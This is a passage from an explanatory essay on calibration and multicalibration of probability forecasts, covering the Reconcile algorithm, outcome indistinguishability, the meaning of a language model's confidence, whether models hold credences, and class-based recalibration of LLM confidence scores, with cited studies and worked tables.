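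Tax and colleagues compared the methods on eleven public datasets by how strong the evidence of miscalibration was in the worst group. Their method reduced the strength of that evidence by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1.4% for the original algorithm.

The last figure is a little unfair to the original algorithm, because Tax and colleagues gave it a short list of groups and then tested it on a very large collection of others. On the groups it was given, it achieved a 36% reduction, compared with 54% for the new method. But developers usually don't know which groups will matter, which is a good argument for the new method. In live tests on 27 of Meta's models, the new method did better on 24 than a standard calibration method that ignores groups.

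I think these results are compatible. Hansen and colleagues checked a few chosen groups and mostly found little to correct when the model was already well calibrated overall. Tax and colleagues started from simple models and checked far more groups. So the correction seems most useful when there is plenty of data and the model has systematic errors in groups that nobody thought to check.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

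In what sense are a multicalibrated model's probabilities correct? Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave one answer in 2021, when they generalized multicalibration to *outcome indistinguishability*.

We use the model to simulate the world by tossing a coin for each case, weighted by the model's forecast, and recording the result as a simulated outcome. We then check whether a given test can distinguish the simulated outcomes from the real ones. For the language model that scored every answer at 0.8, about 40 of its 50 geography answers will be right in the simulation, give or take three, but 48 were actually right. A test that counts correct geography answers can therefore usually distinguish the two, so the model fails that test.

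Dwork and colleagues order the tests by how much information they may use. The simplest use only the case and its outcome, and passing them amounts to being consistent on each class. The next kind may also use the forecast, and passing these amounts to multicalibration. Harder tests may query the model about other cases or inspect its code.

A multicalibrated model's probabilities are as good as the true ones, if there are any, on every test on the list, but they may not be close to them. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with a case much like Barber's two worlds. If God had decided at random, before the start of time, which half of the days would be rainy, a model that always says 50% would pass any test we could write without knowing God's choices, although each of its forecasts would be off by 0.5.

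### Two good models that disagree

Equally good models often disagree about individuals, and passing such tests doesn't rule out this disagreement, known as model multiplicity. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) cites a comparison of three validated heart disease risk scores. Doctors recommend aspirin for patients at high risk but not for those at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used.

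We can produce the same situation with the hundred answers. Suppose one developer corrects the original scores by topic and another corrects them by length. The topic model gives geography answers 0.96 and citations 0.64. The length model gives long answers 0.60 and short ones 0.93, because 56 of the 60 short answers are right.

| Answers | Number | Rate | Topic model | Length model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
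| Short geography | 40 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Long geography | 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Short citations | 20 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Long citations | 30 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, and each matches the rate in every class its developer thought of. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.134 and 0.133, but their probabilities differ by 0.29 or more on 30 of the hundred answers. This looks like the reference class problem again, with two models in place of two classes.

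### Reconcile

Roth and colleagues show that the developers needn't leave it there. Wherever the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the answers on which they disagree form a class that we can check. They turn this into an algorithm called Reconcile:

1. Find the cases where the two forecasts differ by more than ε. If these are less than a share α of all cases, stop.
2. Divide them into the cases where the first model's forecast is higher and those where the second's is.
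3. In each part, compare both models' average forecasts with the actual rate.
4. Correct the model and the part for which this lowers the Brier score most, and start again.

Let ε be 0.1. The topic model gives higher scores to the ten long geography answers, and the length model gives higher scores to the twenty short citations. The largest improvement comes from raising the length model's score for long geography answers from 0.60 to their actual rate of 0.90. The next comes from raising the topic model's score for short citations from 0.64 to 0.85. After these two corrections, the models differ by at most 0.08 on any answer, so the algorithm stops. Both models' Brier scores have improved, to 0.126 and 0.124.

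It's easy to see why this always works. Suppose the models differ by more than ε on at least a share α of the cases. One of the two parts must contain at least α/2 of the cases. Within that part, one model is higher on every case, so the averages also differ by more than ε. Whatever the actual rate is, it can't be within ε/2 of both. Correcting the worse model therefore lowers its Brier score by at least

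(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The algorithm rounds its corrections slightly, which reduces this to αε²/16. If the models start with Brier scores of B₁ and B₂, the theorem guarantees that they will disagree on less than a share α of the cases after at most

16(B₁ + B₂) / (αε²)

corrections, and that neither will be less accurate than it was.

So two people with the same data can't have equally good models that differ substantially on many cases, unless they refuse to improve them. Roth and colleagues say researchers keep finding such models because developers usually look for the best model of a fixed kind, such as a decision tree of a certain depth. Reconcile may return a model of no particular kind, as it did here, where the corrected topic model now takes account of length, but only for citations.

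Suppose both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1, and we want to be 95% confident that their predictions will end up within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases. Roth and Tolbert estimate that this would take about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 samples, which a large company could easily manage.

I'm less confident about these figures than about the theorem because they come from formulas that leave out constant factors. With the constants, the limit on the number of rounds is 16 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.05²) = 25,600. The gap is wider for the number of cases. The explicit guarantee in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, which covers models of any quality and doesn't use the most efficient methods, would require about a billion cases to bring the disagreement below 10% at these settings. These are worst cases, and our two models needed only two corrections, but the example doesn't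 show that 34,000 cases would be enough.

The developers also need data that neither has used for training and that both agree represents the cases they care about. If one thinks next year's questions will be like last year's and the other doesn't, Reconcile can't settle their dispute.

### Does agreement show that the models are right?

After the two corrections, the topic model gives long citations a 0.64 probability of being right and the length model gives them 0.60, but only half of them are right. Reconcile never checked these answers because the two models' predictions for them were close from the start.

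Roth and colleagues state the limit of Reconcile in a heading: "Agreement is Guaranteed; Not Truth". Two models that gave every answer 0.8 would agree perfectly, and Reconcile would return them unchanged. Models often agree for bad reasons, such as having learned from the same data or lacking the same feature. Each correction moves a model closer to the true probabilities on average, but the corrections stop when the models agree, which may be long before either is accurate.

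Still, agreement after Reconcile shows that neither model can be used to expose a large error in the other. To find the error in long citations, somebody has to propose a third model or name the class. Roth and colleagues allow for this with what they call a *contestable model*. The developer sets aside a fixed set of data, and anyone may challenge the model by naming a class. If the class is large enough and the average forecast in it is far enough from the actual rate, the developer corrects the model. Otherwise the challenge fails. Each successful challenge lowers the Brier score, so only a limited number can succeed, and the same data can be used to test a number of challenges that is exponential in the size of the data set.

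That seems to me a real improvement on choosing a class once and for all, because the developer doesn't have to think of every relevant class at the start. But a contestable model is only as good as the challenges people have made to it, so it may still contain errors that nobody has thought to challenge.

### What is left for the individual

Roth and Tolbert conclude that making many predictions eases the reference class problem for models but leaves it in place for the individual. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, about whom two models still disagree after being reconciled. The theorem guarantees that such cases are rare, but it does not resolve his. Roth and colleagues suggest that because these cases are rare, they can be treated more carefully, for example by referring them to a panel of experts or by using whichever forecast is better for the person.

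That is sensible as far as it goes, but the rare cases may not be spread evenly. For a class that contains a share μ of all cases, Roth and colleagues show that two reconciled models' average forecasts can differ by at most

α/μ + ε.

With α and ε both at 0.05, this limit is 0.15 for a class that contains half of the cases. For a class that contains one case in twenty, it is 1.05, which has no effect because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. In the earlier example, four of the 200 history questions, or one in fifty, were about Byzantine coins. Two models could agree on 95% of all questions and disagree completely on the ones about coins.

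Nor does Kasey's problem go away for the people about whom the models agree. Take Alfred at the rodeo, in the version where eleven of the 1,000 spectators paid, and suppose that we want forecasts of non-payment that are consistent on all three of his classes. They must add up to 1 for the ten scouts, to 1 for the three Canadians and to 989 for the whole crowd. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. If we give him a probability *a*, we can satisfy all three conditions as follows:

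| Spectators | Number | Forecast for each |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred | 1 | a |
| Other scouts | 9 | (1 − a)/9 |
| Other Canadians | 2 | (1 − a)/2 |
| Everyone else | 988 | (987 + a)/988 |

This works for any *a* between 0 and 1. Full multicalibration wouldn't help, because its definition exempts forecasts that only a few people share. Without that exemption, we would need to know whether Alfred paid. Two models could also both use *a* = 0.5. Reconcile would then have nothing to correct, and we still wouldn't know whether 0.5 is right for Alfred.

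Chang and colleagues go further and argue that the reference class problem is equivalent to model multiplicity, so Reconcile, by solving model multiplicity, solves both. They support this by quoting Dawid's result about forecasters who pass all his checks, but that result holds only in the limit and is compatible with any forecast for Alfred. Reconcile removes widespread disagreement between models, but a person can face the reference class problem without any such disagreement, as Alfred does.

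## Does a single answer from a language model have a correct probability?

"The probability that a language model's answer is right" can mean at least five different things, even though we can collect thousands of answers and repeat a question as often as we like. Suppose the model is asked the earlier question about the year in which two countries signed a minor treaty. It answers "1887" with a stated confidence of 90%, and 1887 is correct.

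| What the probability describes | How we find it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The truth of this answer | Look up the treaty | 1 |
| The model's accuracy on this prompt | Ask again 100 times; 70 answers are right | 0.70 |
| Answers with the same score | Of 500 benchmark answers with a stated 90%, 390 are right | 0.78 |
| Answers to similar questions | Of 50 earlier questions about minor treaties, 30 answers are right | 0.60 |
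| A credence | Take the model's stated confidence | 0.90 |

(The user may hold a credence too, which needn't be 0.90.)

These numbers describe different things, so they don't contradict one another. If the model had happened to answer 1878 with the same stated confidence, the 1 would become a 0 and the rest of the table would stay the same.

### Fixing the answer

Researchers often define confidence as the probability that a response is correct, given the question and the response. But once both are fixed, the response, such as the year 1887, is either right or wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that the best possible score under this definition is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one.

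*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) labels each response 0 or 1 for correctness, then estimates a distribution of the probabilities readers would give that the response is correct. The distribution makes sense as a description of the readers' credences, since they haven't looked up the answer, but it makes less sense as a description of the response, which has already been labeled correct or incorrect.

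To get a number between 0 and 1 that isn't a credence, we have to condition on something coarser than the full text. The usual definition of perfect calibration does this:

P(correct | score = p) = p.

Grouping answers by score puts the treaty answer in the class of answers scored 0.90, which for our model gives it a probability of 0.78. A different scoring method would put the same answer in a different class.

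Yang and colleagues suggest fixing the question and letting the answer vary. They call the share of right answers over endless repetitions the model's *expected accuracy* on the question, and estimate it from 100 samples. A single answer can be a poor guide to expected accuracy. When they tested a small open model on trivia questions, its expected accuracy ranged from 0 to 1 both among the questions it had just answered wrongly and among those it had just answered correctly.

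If the expected accuracy on a question is μ, then for any score *s* that we give to the question,

(s − μ)² = (average Brier score against single answers) − μ(1 − μ).

For the treaty question, a score of 0.70 equals the expected accuracy exactly, but its average Brier score against single answers is μ(1 − μ) = 0.21. A checker who looked up each answer and scored it 1 or 0 would have a Brier score of 0 against single answers, but the average squared distance between those scores and the expected accuracy would be 0.21.

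The standard we want depends on the decision. If a developer is deciding whether to let the model try four times, the chance that at least one answer is right is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 0.99. A checker who has seen one wrong answer and scored it 0 would predict that more attempts would also fail. Yang and colleagues used this kind of perfect single-answer score to predict whether Qwen3-8B would succeed within 64 attempts on a set of competition math problems. The mean squared error was 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a simple classifier they had trained to predict expected accuracy from the model's internal activations.

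The 0.70 is less useful to a user who has only one answer, because it is the same whether that answer is 1887 or a wrong year. Repeating the prompt avoids the impossibility theorems about cases that never recur, but the resulting number applies to the prompt rather than to her answer.

### Three kinds of score

We need an answer key to calculate the first four numbers in the table. Without one, developers get a confidence score in three main ways.

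The simplest is to ask the model for its confidence, as we did.

Another is to use token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text. If the model gives "18" a probability of 0.9 and then "87" a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.72. But "It was 1887" means the same and has a different product. So researchers often show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and calculate

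P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)].

The third way is to ask the question several times, group the answers that have the same meaning, and use the share that agree with the answer being judged. For 1887 this gives 0.70, the same as the expected accuracy, but only because 1887 is right. If 20 of the 100 samples were 1878, that answer would get an agreement score of 0.20.

Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that agreement depends on settings the user controls. One is the *temperature*, T. Changing it from 1 to T raises every token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model is choosing between two single-token answers with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1. The more likely answer's probability becomes 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at a temperature of 2. Another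 setting discards all but the most likely tokens, and a strict enough version would leave only one answer, with an agreement of 1.

Stated confidence can also be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a task about guessing authors' ages. DeepSeek V4 gave an average confidence of 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5, so its scores could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. This is one unusual task, and stated confidence can be much more accurate. When Yang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b how likely it was to solve each competition problem, the mean squared error of its estimates was 0.019, against 0.306 for random scores. But on hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B's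 estimates were worse than random scores, with an error of 0.467 against 0.311.

The score can also depend on who seems to have given the answer, so it doesn't measure only whether the answer is true. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer when it was presented as their own and when it was presented as the user's. Some wrong answers scored near 0 when presented as the user's and as much as 60% when presented as the model's.

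Model developers rarely publish figures that would help users interpret such scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in any of the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Calibrated on which questions?

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that publishing a calibration figure would not settle the question. If a model gets 70% of a benchmark right, a score of 0.70 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, like Ann's 0.99 for every spectator at the rodeo, but it doesn't show which answers to trust.

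Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Matta and colleagues illustrate this with the questions that the model gets wrong, which nobody could pick out in advance, but it also happens with topics. We could calibrate our model on the benchmark by replacing every stated 0.90 with 0.78. If the model is right on 60% of the questions about minor treaties, the new score would still be 0.18 too high for them.

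Matta and colleagues therefore want scores that are not only calibrated but can also be read as the credences of a coherent believer. They picture such credences as a probability distribution over possible worlds, in each of which every question has one correct answer. The believer is uncertain which world is the actual one. A model's answers, however, vary because the software picks tokens at random. Agreement measures credence only if the share of samples giving an answer equals the model's credence in it. Matta and colleagues call this assumption *sampling faithfulness* and say that research on agreement scores usually relies on it without stating it.

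They compared the three kinds of score on 1,500 short factual questions, using a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen that reasons before answering. For each question they drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.5. They measured calibration error by sorting the scores into 20 bins and taking the root-mean-square gap between score and accuracy.

| | Agreement | Stated confidence | Token-based |
|---|---|---|---|
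| Calibration error | 0.251 | 0.778 | 0.700 |
| Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | 0.825 | 0.559 | 0.596 |
| Average distance of a question's total score from 1 | 0 | 5.055 | 4.132 |

Agreement did best on all three measures, though its 0 in the last row is guaranteed because shares of the same samples always add up to 1. The stated scores were nearly all close to 1, even when the model gave several different answers to the same question. The scores of those answers typically added up to about 6, although at most one could be right.

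The study's best-known result compares two-step questions with easier one-step versions. Answering "Where was the composer of *Carmen* born?" requires working out that the composer was Bizet and then recalling his birthplace, so "Where was Bizet born?" should be easier. On 31% of such pairs, the agreement score was lower for the easier question. This happened only 4.9% of the time with scores that are always close to 1, but this doesn't show that they are better, since they barely change from one question to the next.

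Matta and colleagues offer two explanations for the 31%. Either the model's credences are incoherent, or agreement doesn't measure them.

A third possibility is that some of the 31% are ordinary mistakes. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Verdi wrote *Carmen*, knows where Verdi was born, and has no idea where Bizet was born. If asked where the composer of *Carmen* was born, she will be about 90% confident in her answer, but she will be much less confident if asked where Bizet was born. She is wrong about the opera, but her credences are coherent. Matta and colleagues hold that the easier question, about Bizet, can't deserve a lower score, because anyone who can answer the longer question correctly can also answer the easier one. But they measure the share of the most common answer whether or not it is correct, so a model that is confidently wrong about the first step can break this rule without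 being incoherent.

Rewording a question is a cleaner test because the correct answer stays the same. Rewording changed the agreement score by 0.163 on average. In a smaller trial, Matta and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to think step by step. Its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212, but its sensitivity to rewording fell only from 0.498 to 0.488. They conclude that better calibration doesn't produce coherence. That seems right for rewording, but the same instruction brought the scores for two-step questions 41% closer to what the multiplication rule for probabilities requires.

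### When agreement matches accuracy

It isn't obvious why agreement among a model's repeated answers should have anything to do with accuracy. Developers first train a language model to predict text, not to repeat an answer 70% of the time when that answer has a 70% chance of being right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of when agreement will match accuracy anyway.

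They sample 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, group them by meaning, and take the most common one. A model is *semantically calibrated* on a set of questions if, when the most common answer has a share of 70%, it is right 70% of the time, and likewise for other shares. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that these answers are right only 60% of the time. The model would then predict text better if it made every wording of its most common answer slightly less likely on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would help.
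2. Training on text removes errors that are easy to correct.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes anything, because the adjustment has to start with the first token.

The first step uses the same idea as multicalibration, where every gap between forecasts and outcomes can be used to improve the forecasts. Nakkiran and colleagues have only partial results for the other two steps, so the evidence for the whole theory comes mainly from experiments.

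The theory predicts that models will be semantically calibrated if they have only been through the first stage of training and answer directly. It gives no reason to expect this after further training with rewards, because the model is no longer trained only to predict text. It also gives no reason to expect this when a model reasons at length, because the final answer may be hard to predict before the reasoning starts.

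Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on math problems and factual questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Models with further training were often overconfident. In one family, a version trained to favor preferred answers over rejected ones was much worse calibrated than one trained only to imitate example answers.

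Reasoning also made agreement among samples match accuracy less closely, sometimes because agreement was too low. On grade-school math problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. A user who trusted that share as a confidence score would have doubted answers that were nearly certain to be correct.

This helps explain the results of Matta and colleagues, who used a reasoning model, for which the theory doesn't predict calibration, and a temperature of 0.5, which tends to raise agreement. Most people also use models that have had further training, so they can't count on agreement matching accuracy either. Even when the two match, they do so over a set of questions, so a model could be semantically calibrated on factual questions in general and still be right on only 60% of the treaty questions for which its agreement is 70%.

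### Does a language model have credences?

If a language model has a credence in its answer, the 0.90 might at least be a correct report of that credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean it literally when they attribute degrees of confidence to models. For instance, researchers say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, which would make little sense if the models had none.

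Keeling and Street find it plausible that such credences exist but think the evidence is inconclusive. A model's reports about itself are weak evidence, because it has learned to imitate people who make such reports. Better evidence comes from classifiers that can predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. But the activations might carry this information without being beliefs. For example, if a model had desires that happened to line up with the truth, a classifier could use those just as well.

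Keeling and Street also doubt that we could measure a model's credences if it had them. A stated confidence is one random draw from the many replies the model might have given. The share of repeated draws that agree depends on the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and keeping all tokens, as in training, but they still see no positive reason to think that the resulting shares equal credences. Nakkiran and colleagues have since explained why the shares may match accuracy, which is different from equaling the model's credences.

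Token probabilities raise a problem of translation, because they attach to words, whereas credences attach to claims. Suppose we ask the model whether the two countries signed the treaty in 1887, and it gives these probabilities to its first word:

| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.55 |
| Absolutely | 0.05 |
| No | 0.20 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.08 |

If we count only "yes", the credence is 0.55. But "absolutely" means the same here, so perhaps it should be 0.60. We could also leave out the irrelevant words and divide by the total for clear answers, which gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. However, that ignores "probably", which is relevant because it expresses a degree of confidence. There is no obvious way to combine that degree of confidence with the 12% chance that the model will write the word.

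*Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) argues that recent attempts to show that models can't have beliefs are misguided, and that whether they do is an empirical question. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues propose an account of credence based entirely on token probabilities. But they also give a reason to think a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. A false belief is defective, whereas an internal state of such a model is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting text. They argue that further training can change this by rewarding truthful answers.

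This is in tension with the evidence on calibration. The models whose agreement best matches their accuracy have only learned to predict text, and Hofweber and colleagues' argument implies that these models are the least likely to have beliefs. A score can therefore be well calibrated without being a credence, and a model that does have credences may still be poorly calibrated.

Another approach is to study models' behavior without settling what belief is. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of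 belief, could predict the responses they had held back.

The most capable models' predictions put pairs of responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. This largely answers the worry that a stated confidence is just a random draw, at least for these models and tasks. Weaker models were much less consistent, and when a decision was framed as a bet, they often accepted it only at better odds.

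Keeling and Street could reply that they were asking about mental states that cause behavior, and that a number can predict behavior without causing it. The most relevant evidence comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models multiple-choice questions that the models could decline to answer. In one experiment they shifted the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B toward the pattern found when its confidence was high or the pattern found when it was low. The model declined to answer less often after a shift toward high confidence and more often after a shift toward low confidence.

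Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after they accounted for token probabilities. But it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence can therefore help predict how a model will behave even when it is a poor guide to whether the model's answers are correct.

The case that language models have credences is weakest on coherence. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) gives examples of models breaking basic rules of probability, such as the rule that a specific claim can't be more probable than a general claim it implies. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that a belief should be accurate, coherent, measurable in the same way across topics,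 and used by the system. By that standard, current models do fairly well on use and badly on coherence. But people's credences are often incoherent too, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and we don't usually conclude that people have none.

Even if there are credences, it is unclear what has them. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. The 0.90 for the treaty might therefore belong to the model together with the text it has produced so far, and another run of the same model might give 0.60.

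A user shouldn't simply adopt the model's credence. If she knows that 78% of the model's answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right on a benchmark, and that it gets 60% of questions about minor treaties right, she has good reason to be less confident than the model. Ideally she would know how often it is right about minor treaties when its stated confidence is 90% and its agreement is 70%, but there may be few such answers, or none. She could also look up the treaty. If it confirms the answer, her credence should be close to 1 whatever the other numbers are.

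## How well do class-by-class confidence scores work for language models?

Multicalibration needs a list of classes. A lender can take them from the columns of its records, such as age and income, but a question typed into a language model doesn't come with such labels. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) extended multicalibration to language models by deriving classes from the text itself.

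### Finding classes in text

One method turns each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups questions whose embeddings are close together. The other asks a language model yes-or-no questions about each question, such as whether answering it requires at least high-school knowledge.

They tried this with four open models on six sets of questions. They started from the score described earlier that compares the probabilities of "true" and "false". With classes from embeddings, the average Brier scores were:

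| Question set | Uncorrected | Correction ignoring classes | Original multicalibration | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.203 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The original algorithm did worse than ignoring classes on all six sets. It corrects small groups of answers, whose rates are partly due to chance in the sample. The improved version corrects larger groups, for example all medical answers with a score of at least 0.7 instead of only those with a score of exactly 0.7. It also stops when a correction no longer helps on held-out data. These changes removed the loss, but the gain over ignoring classes was never much more than 0.005.

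Classes made more difference within topics. On the law questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, the typical gap between score and accuracy was 0.36 before any correction. It fell to 0.22 with a correction that ignored classes, and to 0.09 with the improved multicalibration. Multicalibration had the smaller gap of the two corrections on 12 of 16 topics. On religion questions, ignoring classes worked better, and the three figures were 0.30, 0.18 and 0.25.

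### Opposite errors within a topic

A score can be calibrated on a topic and still be badly wrong about answers that we could easily have told apart. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, had the small open model Qwen3-8B reason in writing before it answered, and then corrected its scores by topic. Among new answers about computer security with a corrected score between 70% and 80%, they found this:

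| Reasoning | Answers | Average score | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs several plausible answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The first group's scores are about 26 points too high and the second group's are about 14 points too low. These errors cancel out in the last row, so the scores there seem fine. The difference between 50.0% and 90.6% is about four times its standard error, so it is probably not chance, though this is one example from 39 topics.

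To use this information, Fedorova and colleagues wrote ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, takes back an earlier claim, or checks a step by a second method. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, answered these questions for each piece of reasoning without being given the original question or the correct answer. The answers define ten overlapping classes, which the multicalibration algorithm can use alone or together with topics.

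These are the Brier scores on new questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and the questions in the last two sets require short factual answers.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same score for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Correction ignoring classes | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
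| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning to topics lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% (on PopQA) and 15.0% (on MMLU-Pro).

In the second row, every answer gets a score equal to the model's accuracy *p*, which gives a Brier score of p(1 − p) but doesn't help us decide which answers to trust. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the correction that ignores classes does barely better, so nearly all the improvement over this baseline comes from using the classes.

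Correcting by reasoning alone also improved calibration on topics, compared with ignoring classes, even though the algorithm never used the topics. This is probably because an expression of uncertainty is a sign that the answer may be wrong, whether the question is about nutrition or applied ethics. But correcting by reasoning didn't fully replace correcting by topic on PopQA, where the worst topic had a typical gap of 0.44 after the correction by reasoning and 0.30 after the correction by topic.

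The computer-security example shows a weakness of any fixed list of topics. Scores can be calibrated on a topic even when they are too high for some answers and too low for others, because calibration only requires that errors average out among answers with the same score. A longer list of topics may not separate these answers if they differ in how the model reached them. The ten reasoning classes are also a fixed list, and answers within one class, such as those whose reasoning weighs several options, could still divide into groups with opposite errors.

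Nor does adding classes always help. Fedorova and colleagues prove that new classes can lower the final error only if they offer a better correction than the old ones at some step, or expose an error that the old ones leave behind. They also show that even such a class can do harm. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of answer:

| Kind | True rate | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 |
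| B | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the only class on the list contains A and B, the algorithm changes their scores to 1 and 0 and leaves C at 0.2. If we add a class that contains all three, the algorithm first raises A and C together to 0.8, because that correction lowers the Brier score most. All three kinds then have the same score, and if the tolerance is loose, the algorithm stops there. Roth and colleagues proved that each correction lowers the Brier score, but the algorithm can still end with a higher Brier score than it would have without the added class.

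### A new class for every question

We could do without a list and build a class around each question as it arrives. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, keep a reference set of past questions for which they know whether the model's answer was right. For a new question, they find the 20 nearest past questions. They measure the similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* by

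(u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A simple classifier then predicts whether the new answer is right. It uses the results for the 20 neighbors, their similarities to the new question, and any existing confidence scores.

On real Google searches, GPT-4.1's own estimates had a calibration error (here the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins) of 0.322, compared with 0.029 for the classifier. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one was 0.715 with GPT-4.1's estimates and 0.774 with the classifier. Across three sizes of GPT-4.1 and four question sets, the classifier was best at separating right answers from wrong ones in 11 of 12 cases.

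Much of this improvement has little to do with the neighbors. Rescaling the model's own estimates with a single number, fitted to the same kind of data, reduced the calibration error on the Google searches to 0.016. The classifier also used scores based on agreement among 20 further answers. When Mbacke and colleagues removed those scores, adding the neighbors to the model's estimate raised the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one by only about 0.015 on average, and by 0.035 at most.

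The method also depends on which questions count as near. In the earlier example, a language model got 50% of questions right on coins from other periods and 95% on other Byzantine subjects. If the embedding places a question about a Byzantine coin among other coins, the model will have answered about 10 of its 20 neighbors correctly. If it places the question among Byzantine emperors and churches, the model will have answered about 19 correctly. Mbacke and colleagues did not compare different measures of similarity, so it is unclear how much their scores would change with another.

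Every question has 20 nearest neighbors, even if none is much like it. The classifier can learn to give distant neighbors less weight, but then it must rely on the other scores. Mbacke and colleagues accept that the method needs a reference set large enough to contain good matches.

### How much calibration differs between classes

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) found in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* that LLaMA-65B had a smaller calibration error on MMLU as a whole than on most of its 57 subjects, because overconfidence on some subjects offset underconfidence on others.

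Part of such a difference must be due to chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, ten at each of ten evenly spaced levels of confidence. Its measured calibration error will be about 0.10 on average, because the share of right answers varies so much in groups of ten. With 10,000 questions, it would be about 0.01. So subjects with few questions will look worse than the whole dataset even if the model is just as well calibrated on them. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern on a second dataset with more questions per class, which suggests that chance doesn't explain all of the difference.

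Language makes a large difference for some models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models on human translations of MMLU into 14 languages. The calibration errors for five of them, in percentage points, were:

| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
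| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

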